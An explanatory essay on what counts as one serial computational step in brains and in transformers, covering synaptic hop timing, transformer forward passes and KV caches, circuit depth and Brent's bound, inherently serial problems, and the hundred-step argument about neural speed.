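# What counts as one serial computational step in brains and in transformers

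## Serial and parallel processing in brains and transformers

A serial step is a piece of computation that has to finish before the next one can start, because the next one needs its result. Long division is serial, since each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the digit before. Thirty exam papers can be marked in parallel, by thirty teachers at once. The human brain and the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model, both combine serial and parallel processing. People who compare how fast an AI model and a person think often divide the steps per second of one by those of the other, and the result depends heavily on what they count as a step.

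Two published calculations show how heavily speed comparisons between brains and transformers depend on what counts as a step. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as an illustration of what physics permits, not a measurement of any existing model. Ege Erdil, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), instead counts tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes in and puts out. Erdil assumes a model with about 100 layers, two matrix multiplications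 in a row per layer, and about 100 microseconds for each multiplication on the chips of the time. That gives 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. A model running on ordinary AI chips is therefore roughly level with a person if the steps are tokens, but thousands of times faster if they are transistor operations.

### Neurons, cortical areas and rhythms

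Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, estimates that a human brain contains between 61 and 99 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and argues that the evidence does not justify the popular figure of 86 billion. Around 16 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, though the averages from the three studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, range from about 10 to 21 billion.

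A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), describes how a signal passes from one neuron to another. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump is called a spike, and a neuron that produces one is said to fire. The spike travels down the axon to its branching ends, which almost touch the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it triggers the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, pushing its voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). The expected size of this push is the synapse's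 weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons.

One push is rarely enough. Maass (1997), in *Networks of Spiking Neurons*, gives typical values: a resting voltage of about −70 millivolts, a threshold of about −50, and a change of at most a few millivolts for each incoming spike. Several excitatory inputs therefore have to arrive close together before the neuron fires, and inhibitory inputs can cancel them. In Maass's simple model, the voltage of neuron v at time t, measured from its resting level, is

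P_v(t) = Σ_u Σ_s w_uv · ε_uv(t − s)

The sum runs over every neuron u that has a synapse onto v, and over every time s at which u fired. The weight w_uv is the strength of the synapse, and the function ε_uv describes how the effect of each spike on P_v builds up and fades. Neuron v fires when P_v crosses the threshold. The threshold then rises briefly, which prevents v from firing again immediately.

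A neuron sums its inputs in parallel. Its dendrites take in signals from thousands of other neurons, according to the open psychology textbook Noba, and those signals can all act at the same time. The neuron passes nothing new to the next one until it spikes, so this part is serial. The passage from one neuron's spike to a spike in the next is called a synaptic hop, and it is the obvious first candidate for a serial step in the brain.

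Real neurons are more complicated than the formula. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points out that they carry graded signals as well as all-or-nothing ones, and that some communicate through electrical currents instead of neurotransmitters. One stretch-detecting neuron in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Carlsmith notes that some chemicals also spread through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of neurons, which is hard to describe as a step from one cell to the next. In most artificial networks the designer decides the order of the stages, and Maass remarks that such models trivialize the timing of steps. In a network of spiking neurons, exactly when each cell fires can be part of the computation.

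On a larger scale, the cortex divides into areas, patches with their own connections and specialities. In vision, signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, V1, then to areas such as V2 and V4, and on to regions that specialise in faces and other kinds of object. Connections that run up this sequence are feedforward, those that run back down are feedback, and those that stay within one area are lateral. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues describe how well the brain fits this sequence in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024). Signals do cross more synapses and take longer to reach the higher areas. But about two-thirds of all possible connections between pairs of areas exist, usually in both directions and at similar densities, and some feedforward connections skip levels. Counting each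 area as one serial step doesn't give a single number of steps between V1 and a face region, because signals reach a given area by many routes, some with few synapses and some with many, and areas at different levels overlap in when they respond.

The layers of the cortex do not correspond to the layers of a transformer. They are sheets of cells, up to six of them, stacked within a cortical area. In the primate visual system, the upper layers supply most of the feedforward connections and the lower layers most of the feedback, according to *Layer 6 corticocortical neurons are a major route for intra- and interhemispheric feedback*.

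A brain rhythm is the up-and-down swing in voltage that appears when the inputs to many neurons rise and fall together. An electrode in the brain picks up the voltage outside nearby cells, and *Gamma Rhythms in the Brain* (Jia and Kohn, 2011) describes how researchers split this recording into fast and slow fluctuations. The fast fluctuations contain the spikes of individual neurons. The slow ones, called the local field potential, mostly reflect the summed synaptic input to a whole population, and this is where rhythms appear. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the same kind of summed activity from much larger populations, as *Breaking Down a Rhythm* notes. Neuroscientists name rhythms by their frequency, with theta a slow one and gamma a fast one.

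Unlike a spike, which a neuron generates and passes to other neurons, a gamma wave does not actively travel from cell to cell. Jia and Kohn conclude that gamma can play a role in processing only if spike timing depends on it meaningfully. Whether it does is disputed, but if so, a gamma cycle might be something like a clock tick.

### The path of a token through a transformer

A transformer has nothing like a spike, and its designers fix the order of its operations in advance. Suppose a language model has to predict the token after "Water boils at a hundred" and, for simplicity, that each word is one token.

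1. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a long list of numbers, the token's embedding. It also adds information about the token's position in the text.
2. This list becomes the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the model takes as input and adds to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel between the parts.
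3. The first layer begins with attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. This is how the stream for "hundred" can come to contain the fact that the sentence concerns boiling water. Attention consists of several "heads", which *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes as operating in parallel, each adding its own contribution to the stream.
4. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It typically expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the list back to its old length. The result goes into the stream too.
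5. The second layer repeats the procedure on the updated stream, and so on up the stack. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers, a figure that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives as an example.
6. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, perhaps "degrees". This is sampling.
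7. The new token joins the text, and the model runs again with "degrees" as its latest input.

One run through all the layers is a forward pass. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the effect of a layer as a sum of the old stream, the attention contribution and the MLP contribution. That is right, but it hides the order. With normalisation left out, the order is easier to see in two lines:

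h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the streams as they enter the layer. The MLP takes h′ as its input, so it can't start until attention has finished, and the next layer can't start until the MLP has finished.

The model keeps the numbers that attention will need again from each earlier position and layer in a store called the KV cache, so it doesn't start from scratch with every new token. Information in this store can move forward through the text and up through the layers, but never down, and this restriction matters a great deal for counting steps. For example, what the model stored at layer 40 while processing "hundred" is available at layer 40 when it processes "degrees", and can influence everything above, but layers 1 to 39 have no access to it.

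Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these stored results "depth-frozen" in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. The top layer's output is not stored. The model uses it to choose a token and then discards it, so only the token returns to the first layer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 conveys at most 16 bits, while the top layer's output is typically a list of thousands of numbers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) conclude in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that if a problem needs more serial steps than one pass through the stack allows, a standard transformer has to write intermediate results out as tokens, called a chain of thought.

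The same restriction also lets the model process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, because no layer needs a higher layer's result from an earlier token. A ten-page prompt requires far more arithmetic than a one-line prompt, but in GPT-3 the serial chain is 96 layers long in both cases. When the model writes, however, each new token has to wait for the one before, so a hundred tokens of output from a 96-layer model require a chain of about 9,600 layers.

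This all holds for standard transformers, but researchers have begun to build other kinds. Wang and colleagues feed the previous top-layer state back into the first layer along with the sampled token. Their billion-parameter models matched or approached standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The design passes more information from one token to the next but does not lengthen the overall chain of serial steps, which is still the number of layers times the number of tokens written. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also feeds back the final state, together with the outputs of individual attention and MLP parts. It's hard for outsiders to tell which designs the leading companies use. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier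 models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that refers to the depth between one token and the next, those models are unlikely to contain long hidden loops.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one job takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of jobs finished per unit of time. If a load of laundry needs forty minutes in a washer and then fifty in a dryer, its latency is ninety minutes. A launderette that goes from one washer and one dryer to twenty of each can raise its throughput twentyfold. Each load still takes ninety minutes, because it has to be washed before it can be dried.

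Similarly, the chips that run a language model on a server can produce tokens for many users at once in the 20 milliseconds that Erdil allows for a token. The limit of 50 tokens a second applies only to tokens in sequence, where each depends on all the earlier ones.

Extra chips can also reduce latency, up to a point, by dividing the work within a single step. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* treats a forward pass as mainly L matrix multiplications in sequence. Steinhardt cuts each multiplication into blocks of R by R numbers and gives every block its own chip, so each chip does about R³ operations per multiplication. If a chip can do C operations a second, the whole pass takes about L·R³/C seconds. Smaller blocks make the pass faster but leave each chip working below its full capacity, so throughput falls. Adding chips does not remove the factor L, because the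 multiplications still run in sequence.

Erdil thinks discussions of AI and human cognition should mostly drop clock speeds and compare throughput, the total arithmetic each side can do. This seems right for estimating how much thinking all the world's AI systems could do in a year. But to estimate how soon one of them can finish a line of thought in which every step depends on the one before, we need the latency of a step and the number of steps.

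Brains and transformers both perform few serial steps relative to the amount of computation they do in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe transformers as doing vast parallel computation across the tokens of a text, but only limited serial computation unless the model writes out a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues find that in open-weight models, which anyone can download, the serial depth between tokens mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. When most of the computation happens within steps, a count of steps per second means little without some idea of how much computation each step involves. A transistor flip changes the state of one switch, while Erdil estimates that one token takes between 100 billion and a trillion arithmetic operations.

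## What makes something one serial step

Computer scientists measure how serial a computation is by drawing it as a graph. Each operation is a node, and an arrow runs from one operation to another if the second needs the first one's result. To compute (a + b) × (c + d), for example, a machine can do the two additions at the same time, but the multiplication has to wait for both. The graph has three nodes, and its longest path runs through two of them.

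The number of nodes is the work, W, and the number of operations on the longest path is the depth, D. Here W = 3 and D = 2.

### Work, depth and Brent's bound

A single processor needs W steps, because it does one operation at a time. With a processor for every operation, the time falls to D steps. For numbers of processors in between there is Brent's bound, named after the mathematician Richard Brent. If T_p is the number of steps that p processors need, then

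T_p ≤ W/p + D

We can prove this by sorting the operations into levels, based on the length of the longest path that leads to each. Operations on the same level can't depend on each other, so the processors can divide them up in any way. If level i contains W_i operations, p processors finish it in W_i/p steps, rounded up, which is less than W_i/p + 1. Summing this over all D levels gives the bound.

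Every schedule takes at least W/p steps and at least D steps, so Brent's bound is at most twice the best possible time. For example, a thousand processors can finish a computation with a million operations and a depth of 1,000 in at most 2,000 steps. A million processors would still take at least 1,000 steps, so using a thousand times as many processors can at most halve the time. The bound assumes that every operation takes equally long and that moving data between processors takes no time, which is not true of real chips.

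### The choice of gate

Suppose a machine has to add 1,024 numbers. It can keep a running total and add one number at a time, which takes 1,023 steps, each dependent on the one before. Or it can add the numbers in pairs to get 512 sums, add those in pairs to get 256, and so on. After 10 rounds one number is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The work is the same 1,023 additions, but the depth has fallen from 1,023 to 10. (With only 32 processors, the tree takes 36 steps. Brent's bound gives 42.)

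Both methods use adders with two inputs. If the machine has adders that take more inputs at once, the depth falls further:

| Adder | Arrangement | Serial steps | Additions inside each step of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | one at a time | 1,023 | 1 |
| 2 inputs | tree | 10 | 1 |
| 4 inputs | tree | 5 | 3 |
| 32 inputs | tree | 2 | 31 |
| any number of inputs | single gate | 1 | 1,023 |

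The number of serial steps it takes to add 1,024 numbers depends on what a single gate may do. The number of inputs a gate combines, its fan-in, matters a great deal for brains and transformers, since a neuron combines thousands of signals and a matrix multiplication sums thousands of products. The count can also go up if a single addition is divided into smaller steps. Adding two long numbers on paper involves carrying digits from column to column, and an electronic adder likewise contains a chain of smaller logic gates.

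Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function has to be smooth apart from a few breaks. They try this out on a toy network with one input number, two layers of four artificial neurons each, and one output number:

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative, which makes 2 steps.
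- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), sums the products in a tree (2 steps) and again replaces negative results with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output stage multiplies and sums but leaves negative numbers alone, which makes 3.

The total is 9, where someone counting layers would have said three.

Sheffield and colleagues, in a paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They see no good reason to allow only certain operations, and they point out that depth is meaningful only if the precision of the numbers is fixed. Under their rule the toy network has a depth of 1, because its output depends on only one number and a single gate can compute any function of that number. The difference is smaller for real models. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues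 calculate a depth of at most 4,490 and Redwood Research at most 1,954, though some of that gap comes from more careful accounting.

### Circuit depth and the lookup table

The running total and the tree compute the same sum, yet one graph is a hundred times deeper than the other. To get a number that belongs to the function itself, theorists take the shallowest circuit that computes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a neural network f with S parameters as

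Depth(f) = min over circuits C for f, of size polynomial in S, of (longest path in C)

"Polynomial" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of S, such as S² or S³. With this definition, nobody has to decide whether a normalisation operation, for example, is its own layer or part of another.

The size limit is there to rule out lookup tables. Without it, a circuit could compute any yes-or-no function of n bits by comparing the input with every n-bit string for which the right answer is yes, and outputting yes if any of them matches. If gates can have any number of inputs, this takes three steps: flipping some bits, running all the tests, and combining the results. With two-input gates, it takes roughly n steps, plus a few more for the tests. In both cases, the depth doesn't depend on how long the original computation was, so a function that took a trillion serial steps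 would appear almost as shallow as a trivial one.

A circuit that stores every answer in advance must be very large, because there are 2ⁿ possible inputs of n bits. For n = 300 that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to say that a system does no sophisticated serial reasoning just because someone could in principle store all its answers this way. The size limit rules out such circuits.

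The polynomial limit on circuit size makes little difference for today's transformers, because their input consists of so many numbers that a lookup table built from two-input gates would be deeper than the network. The limit would matter for a network that runs for far more steps than it has input numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might still allow other unreasonable circuits, and suggest that for practical decisions experts may have to judge which circuits are natural. Redwood Research objects that a polynomial limit is meaningful only for a family of ever larger networks, since any single circuit is smaller than some polynomial. Its definition instead caps the circuit at 10²⁶ gates.

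Finding the shallowest circuit is a separate problem, and it is probably intractable for networks of any substantial size. A working circuit proves that the minimum depth is no greater than its own depth. Proving that the minimum is no smaller would require ruling out every shallower circuit within the size limit. The published depths of neural networks are therefore upper bounds on the minimum depth.

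### How a computation runs and how serial it has to be

Mamba, a language model architecture from 2023, is less serial than it looks. It keeps a running summary of the text so far, called its state, and usually updates the state one token at a time, which takes 1,024 steps in a row for a text of 1,024 tokens. But Redwood Research notes that a mathematically equivalent method runs in parallel, and its extra depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

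This works because of the form of the update. If h is the state, then at token t

h_t = A_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

where A_t and b_t depend on the token but not on the state. Suppose the state is a single number, one token's update is "double it and add 3", and the next token's is "triple it and add 1". Together they make "multiply by 6 and add 10", and a machine can work that out before it knows the state. It can merge all the updates in pairs, then merge the merged ones, just like the tree of sums. For 1,024 tokens that takes 10 rounds. Each merge does more arithmetic than a simple update, so the parallel method buys its lower depth with extra work.

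The older recurrent neural network (RNN) doesn't allow this, because it puts the state through a nonlinear function at every token, and two such updates generally don't combine into one short rule. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrast to explain why it classes RNNs as serial and Mamba as parallel. It says that a 96-layer RNN has to take 96 sequential steps for each token. That is too many if each layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, because layer 1 can then start on the second token while layer 2 is still working on the first. The longest path goes through the layers once and along the text once, so its length grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues find. For 1,000 tokens, it has about 1,100 steps rather than 96,000.

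Sometimes a shallower computation requires a completely different method. The determinant is a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method, clears one column at a time, and each step depends on the one before, so a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes about 1,000 rounds. Another algorithm uses only additions and multiplications. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions a general result that circuits of this type can always be converted to a depth of order (log n)². For n = 1,000, that is a constant multiple of about 100.

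Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and clean it up over many steps, each of which takes the previous step's output as input. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network doing the cleaning has a fixed depth, these steps don't let the model solve problems that constant-depth circuits can't. This is because the output gets arbitrarily close to its final form after a limited number of steps, and the rest change almost nothing. This fits other researchers' findings that image quality stops improving after about 300 steps, and that one language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The proof covers only well-trained models whose output doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so extra steps might still add computational power when outputs are longer.

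### Inherently serial problems

Most theorists think that some long computations cannot be flattened like this. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the input, and inherently serial otherwise. For an input of a million items, log₂ n is about 20 and its square about 400.

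The choice of gates matters less here than it did for the sum. Liu and colleagues allow gates with any number of inputs, including one that outputs the majority value of its inputs. Replacing each of these with two-input gates multiplies the depth by roughly log n, so a depth that was a power of log n is still a power of log n.

The conjecture is that some problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial. One of the most likely examples is the circuit value problem: given a diagram of logic gates and the input bits, find the output. The obvious method works through the gates in order. Computer scientists have shown that little computation is needed to translate any problem solvable in polynomial time into this one, so a shallow method for it would give shallow methods for all of them. That would be astonishing, but nobody has ruled it out. In an online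 companion to their paper, Liu and colleagues say that the conjecture is a belief, not a theorem. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. A proof of this conjecture would have to separate traditional complexity classes, and according to Computational Complexity, the VP ≠ VNP proof provides no technique for doing that.

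The companion illustrates the idea with balls bouncing in a box. For a single ball, a formula gives its position after ten seconds without following each bounce. With five balls, every collision depends on where earlier collisions sent them, and Liu and colleagues say that no shortcut exists. But the theory concerns how depth grows as a problem gets larger, so it can't show that five balls, or any other problem of fixed size, need a certain number of steps. The better argument is that a large enough arrangement of colliding balls can simulate any computer, as Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982. Predicting where the balls end up is then as hard as running the computer's program.

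The Serial Scaling Hypothesis applies this to machine learning, proposing that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. Liu and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments as evidence. On a task in which a simulated humanoid learns to move, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096. On four sets of mathematics problems, language models did better with long chains of reasoning than with a majority vote among shorter ones, for the same total number of tokens.

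These experiments show that depth helps the networks we know how to train, but the tasks may still have shallow solutions that training failed to find. Liu and colleagues also note that a problem can be inherently serial in the worst case and still have a quick parallel solution for most of the cases that come up, and that an approximate answer may be enough. For example, nobody can follow every molecule of air in a room for ten seconds, but predicting the temperature and pressure doesn't require it.

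### Five conditions for a good unit

The examples above suggest five conditions that a unit should meet to count as a serial step. A unit may meet only some of them, and a speed comparison is more trustworthy when the brain's unit and the transformer's unit both meet more of them.

1. Dependence: the next step needs this one's result, as in long division. The frames of a film appear one after another, 24 a second, but a projector doesn't need the result of one frame to show the next.
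2. Bounded work: there is a limit to how much one step can do, whatever the size of the problem. An adder with 32 inputs does at most 31 additions. An adder with no limit on its inputs does 1,023 additions for 1,024 numbers and 999,999 for a million, and each sum counts as one step.
3. Indivisibility: the step contains no shorter chain of the same kind. "Bake a loaf" is a poor unit for a recipe, because mixing, kneading and baking already form a chain inside it. Multiplying two numbers is a fine unit if the steps are arithmetic operations. It does contain a chain of logic gates, but those are steps of a different kind.
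4. Regularity: each step takes about as long as the others and does about the same thing. Chess moves fail, since one can take two seconds and the next forty minutes. Circuit depth can run into the same trouble with content. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, two normalisation routines add about 200 steps per layer to the count, although each works on only sixteen numbers. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in its own definition.
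5. Necessity: skipping the step, or running it in parallel with the others, would change the result. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 steps, and each depends on the last, but none of them is necessary, because 100 × 101 / 2 gives the same answer. We can check dependence by looking at how one particular system runs. Necessity is a claim about every reasonably sized circuit for the same function, and usually the best evidence for it is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

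## The synaptic hop: one neuron driving the next

In a synaptic hop, a spike travels down the axon, the synapse passes the signal on, the resulting voltage change spreads along the dendrite to the cell body, and the voltage there rises to the firing threshold. People who count steps in the brain usually allow 5 or 10 milliseconds per hop. Between neighbouring cells, the signal takes only a millisecond or two to travel, and most of the remaining time is spent waiting for the voltage to reach the threshold.

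### The time budget of a hop

In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (2025), Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues timed signals between connected pairs of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in slices of human and rat brain. They triggered a spike in one cell and measured the time until the voltage in the other's cell body started to rise. This delay averaged 1.1 milliseconds in both species, although the signal travelled farther in the human cells, about 0.4 millimetres compared with 0.26 in the rat cells.

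Spikes ran along the axons at about 0.85 metres per second, so they crossed the 0.27 millimetres of human axon in a third of a millisecond. Synaptic potentials spread along human dendrites at only 0.09 metres per second. At that speed the last 0.13 millimetres should take 1.4 milliseconds, longer than the 1.1 milliseconds Oláh and colleagues measured for the whole trip. The figures probably conflict because the 1.1 milliseconds covers only the time until the voltage starts to rise, before most of the potential has arrived. *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network*, a 2026 simulation study, uses a delay of half a millisecond for the synapse itself.

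By now the second neuron has received a signal, but it hasn't fired. How long that takes is easiest to see in the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a leaky container that fires when its voltage reaches a threshold θ. Suppose the neuron starts at voltage V₀ and receives a steady input that would eventually bring it to V∞. If V∞ is above the threshold, the neuron fires after

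t = τ · ln((V∞ − V₀) / (V∞ − θ))

Here τ, the membrane time constant, describes how slowly the voltage responds. *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons* (Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues, 2001) uses 20 milliseconds for excitatory cells. With Maass's typical values, the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. A neuron at rest then takes 32 milliseconds to fire if its input would raise the voltage by 25 millivolts, 14 milliseconds if the input would raise it by 40, and 4.5 milliseconds if the input would raise it by 100. But if earlier inputs have already brought the voltage to within 2 millivolts of the threshold, the 40-millivolt input makes the neuron fire in 1.9 milliseconds instead of 14.

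In a working brain, some neurons always have this head start. Panzeri and colleagues explain that spontaneous activity keeps them close to their threshold, so a new stimulus can change their firing within a few milliseconds. A neuron can also fire quickly when many inputs arrive at once. In *Conduction velocity of intracortical axons in monkey primary visual cortex grows with distance*, Zhaoping (2025) puts the usual integration time at several milliseconds or longer, but notes that an electric shock can fire the receiving cell within a fraction of a millisecond because it sets off spikes in many axons simultaneously.

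Recordings from slices of human cortex in *Complex Events Initiated by Individual Spikes in the Human Cerebral Cortex* show that a signal can take much longer to fire a neuron than to reach it. A spike in one pyramidal cell produced a push in a directly connected pyramidal cell after 0.9 milliseconds on average. When the signal had to pass through at least one other neuron, it took 10 milliseconds, with a wide spread. Extra travel can't account for most of the added 9 milliseconds, so most of that time must have gone into bringing the intermediate neurons to threshold. Single spikes in 177 of the 681 pyramidal cells set off these relayed responses, so one push is sometimes enough to fire a neuron in human cortex.

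Within a few millimetres, distance affects the time per hop less than a constant conduction speed would imply. Neuroscientists have long quoted a median speed of 0.33 metres per second for axons that run sideways within V1. Zhaoping re-examined the 156 monkey recordings behind that figure and found that most covered less than 2 millimetres. The speed rose with distance, to about 1.4 metres per second at 3 millimetres and 3.4 metres per second beyond 5. The longest connections therefore had delays of about 1.6 milliseconds, shorter than those of many short connections, although only three recordings covered that distance. A spike takes about 1.25 milliseconds to travel from V1 to the next area, V2.

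Connections between distant areas of the human cortex are 1 to 15 centimetres long, according to *Standing and travelling waves in a spherical brain model*. We have to rely on modellers' assumptions for the speeds. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation in the marmoset cerebral cortex* uses 3.5 metres per second for a small monkey, and *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* uses 10 metres per second for humans. At these speeds, a spike would take 10 to 29 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, which is at least as long as the receiving neuron typically needs to reach its threshold.

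| Connection | Axon | Synapse and dendrite | Rise to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cells | 0.3 ms | 1–2 ms | under 1 ms to over 30 ms, often 5–15 ms |
| V1 to V2 | 1.25 ms | 1–2 ms | the same |
| Areas 10 cm apart | 10–29 ms | 1–2 ms | the same |

The threshold column combines the measurements above with the worked examples, so it gives only a rough idea.

### The hundred-step argument

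In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue that the brain can't work like a conventional computer program. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, call the result the hundred-step rule. It goes as follows:

1. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second.
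2. The basic computing speed of a neuron is a few milliseconds.
3. So the brain solves such problems in about a hundred time steps.
4. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks, and were far less general.

Feldman and colleagues conclude that any model of how people do these things can take at most about a hundred steps, so it must do a great deal in parallel at each step.

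The half second includes the time the eye takes to respond to light and the muscles take to produce an answer, so fewer than a hundred steps are left for the decision itself. The figure of a hundred also assumes that "a few milliseconds" means five. At 3 milliseconds per neuron, half a second allows 167 steps, and at 10 it allows 50.

In his lecture slides *Spikes and Computation in Sensory Processing*, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe explains the 5 milliseconds as the interval between spikes. This is an odd choice, since that interval is how long a neuron takes to fire again, not how long the next neuron takes to respond. It also implies 200 spikes a second, about twice as fast as cortical neurons usually fire at their most active. But the estimate still holds if we use the duration of a hop instead. If a hop between nearby cells takes 2 to 15 milliseconds, 33 to 250 hops fit in half a second.

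A page from the University of Hong Kong's philosophy department raises two objections to the argument. The first is that the number of steps depends on how complex a step is. Clicking "print" could count as one step, or each letter on the page could count as one. The second is that conventional AI programs don't have to run serially either, which weakens the case against conventional AI but doesn't affect the number of hops. The first objection is more serious for comparing brains and computers. A hundred hops and a hundred lines of code match only in number, and the argument limits how many steps happen in sequence but not how much happens in each one.

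Feldman and colleagues knew that steps differ in what they can do. They note that electronic components switched about a million times faster than neurons, but an element on an ordinary chip rarely connected to more than six others, while a neuron connects to thousands. They also estimate that one neuron can send another only a few bits of information in the time available. A neuron therefore can't send a complicated thought whole to another neuron, and much of the knowledge has to be stored in the connections.

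### Ten layers of neurons in 100 to 150 milliseconds

A hundred is only the number of hops that would fit into half a second. In 1989 Thorpe and Michel Imbert estimated the number that actually occur more closely by counting the layers of neurons along a known path. *Spike-based strategies for rapid processing* (Thorpe, Delorme and VanRullen, 2001) restates the argument. Some neurons in a monkey's brain respond selectively to faces, food or familiar objects only 100 to 150 milliseconds after a picture appears. To reach them from the light-sensitive cells of the eye, the signal has to cross about ten layers of neurons, which leaves little more than 10 milliseconds for each layer. Cortical neurons rarely fire more than 100 times a second, so in 10 milliseconds a neuron can fire once or not at all.

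Thorpe and Gautrais, in *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony*, give approximate times at which neurons in each part of the monkey's visual system respond:

| Stage | Response after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex | 30–50 ms |
| V1 | 40–60 ms |
| V2 | 50–70 ms |
| V4 | 60–80 ms |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 70–90 ms |
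| Anterior inferotemporal cortex, where many cells respond to faces | 80–100 ms |

The retina takes up much of the first 30 milliseconds because its light-sensitive cells amplify the signal through a slow chemical process. The signal then moves up one area every 10 milliseconds. Thorpe and Gautrais subtract some time for slow axons and estimate 5 to 10 milliseconds of computation per cortical stage. If a spike travels from V1 to V2 in 1.25 milliseconds, the computation time is probably near the top of that range.

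But an area can contain more than one hop. In their own computer simulation, Thorpe and Gautrais put two kinds of V1 neurons on successive levels: simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and complex cells, which combine the output of simple cells and are less particular about the place. If most areas have two such levels, 10 milliseconds per area means about 5 per hop. Panzeri and colleagues got a similar figure by simulating a chain of four layers, each with 800 excitatory neurons. With signals running only forwards, information reached each layer 5 milliseconds after the one before, even though the effect of a single spike at a synapse faded with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Their simulation left out the travel time along axons, so a real hop would be somewhat slower. (When they let neurons within a layer excite each other in a useful way, the figure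 went up to about 15 milliseconds.)

In the traditional view, neurons communicate through their firing rate, but one spike is too few to estimate a rate accurately. Assuming that spikes come at random around an average rate, Thorpe and colleagues calculate that a neuron that fires once in 10 milliseconds could have a true rate anywhere from 5 to 474 spikes a second, with 90% confidence. To estimate a rate of 100 spikes a second to within 10 either way in the same 10 milliseconds, the brain would need 281 neurons that all carry the same message.

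They propose that the order of firing carries the information instead. This could work because, according to the formula for the rise to threshold, a more strongly driven neuron fires sooner. Ten neurons can fire in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million, which is enough for over 21 bits. Counting only how many of the ten have fired distinguishes 11 cases, or about 3.5 bits. In the simulation, each retinal cell fired only once per image, and the later levels still picked out the contours. This shows that one spike per neuron can be enough for the early stages of vision, but not that the brain uses the order.

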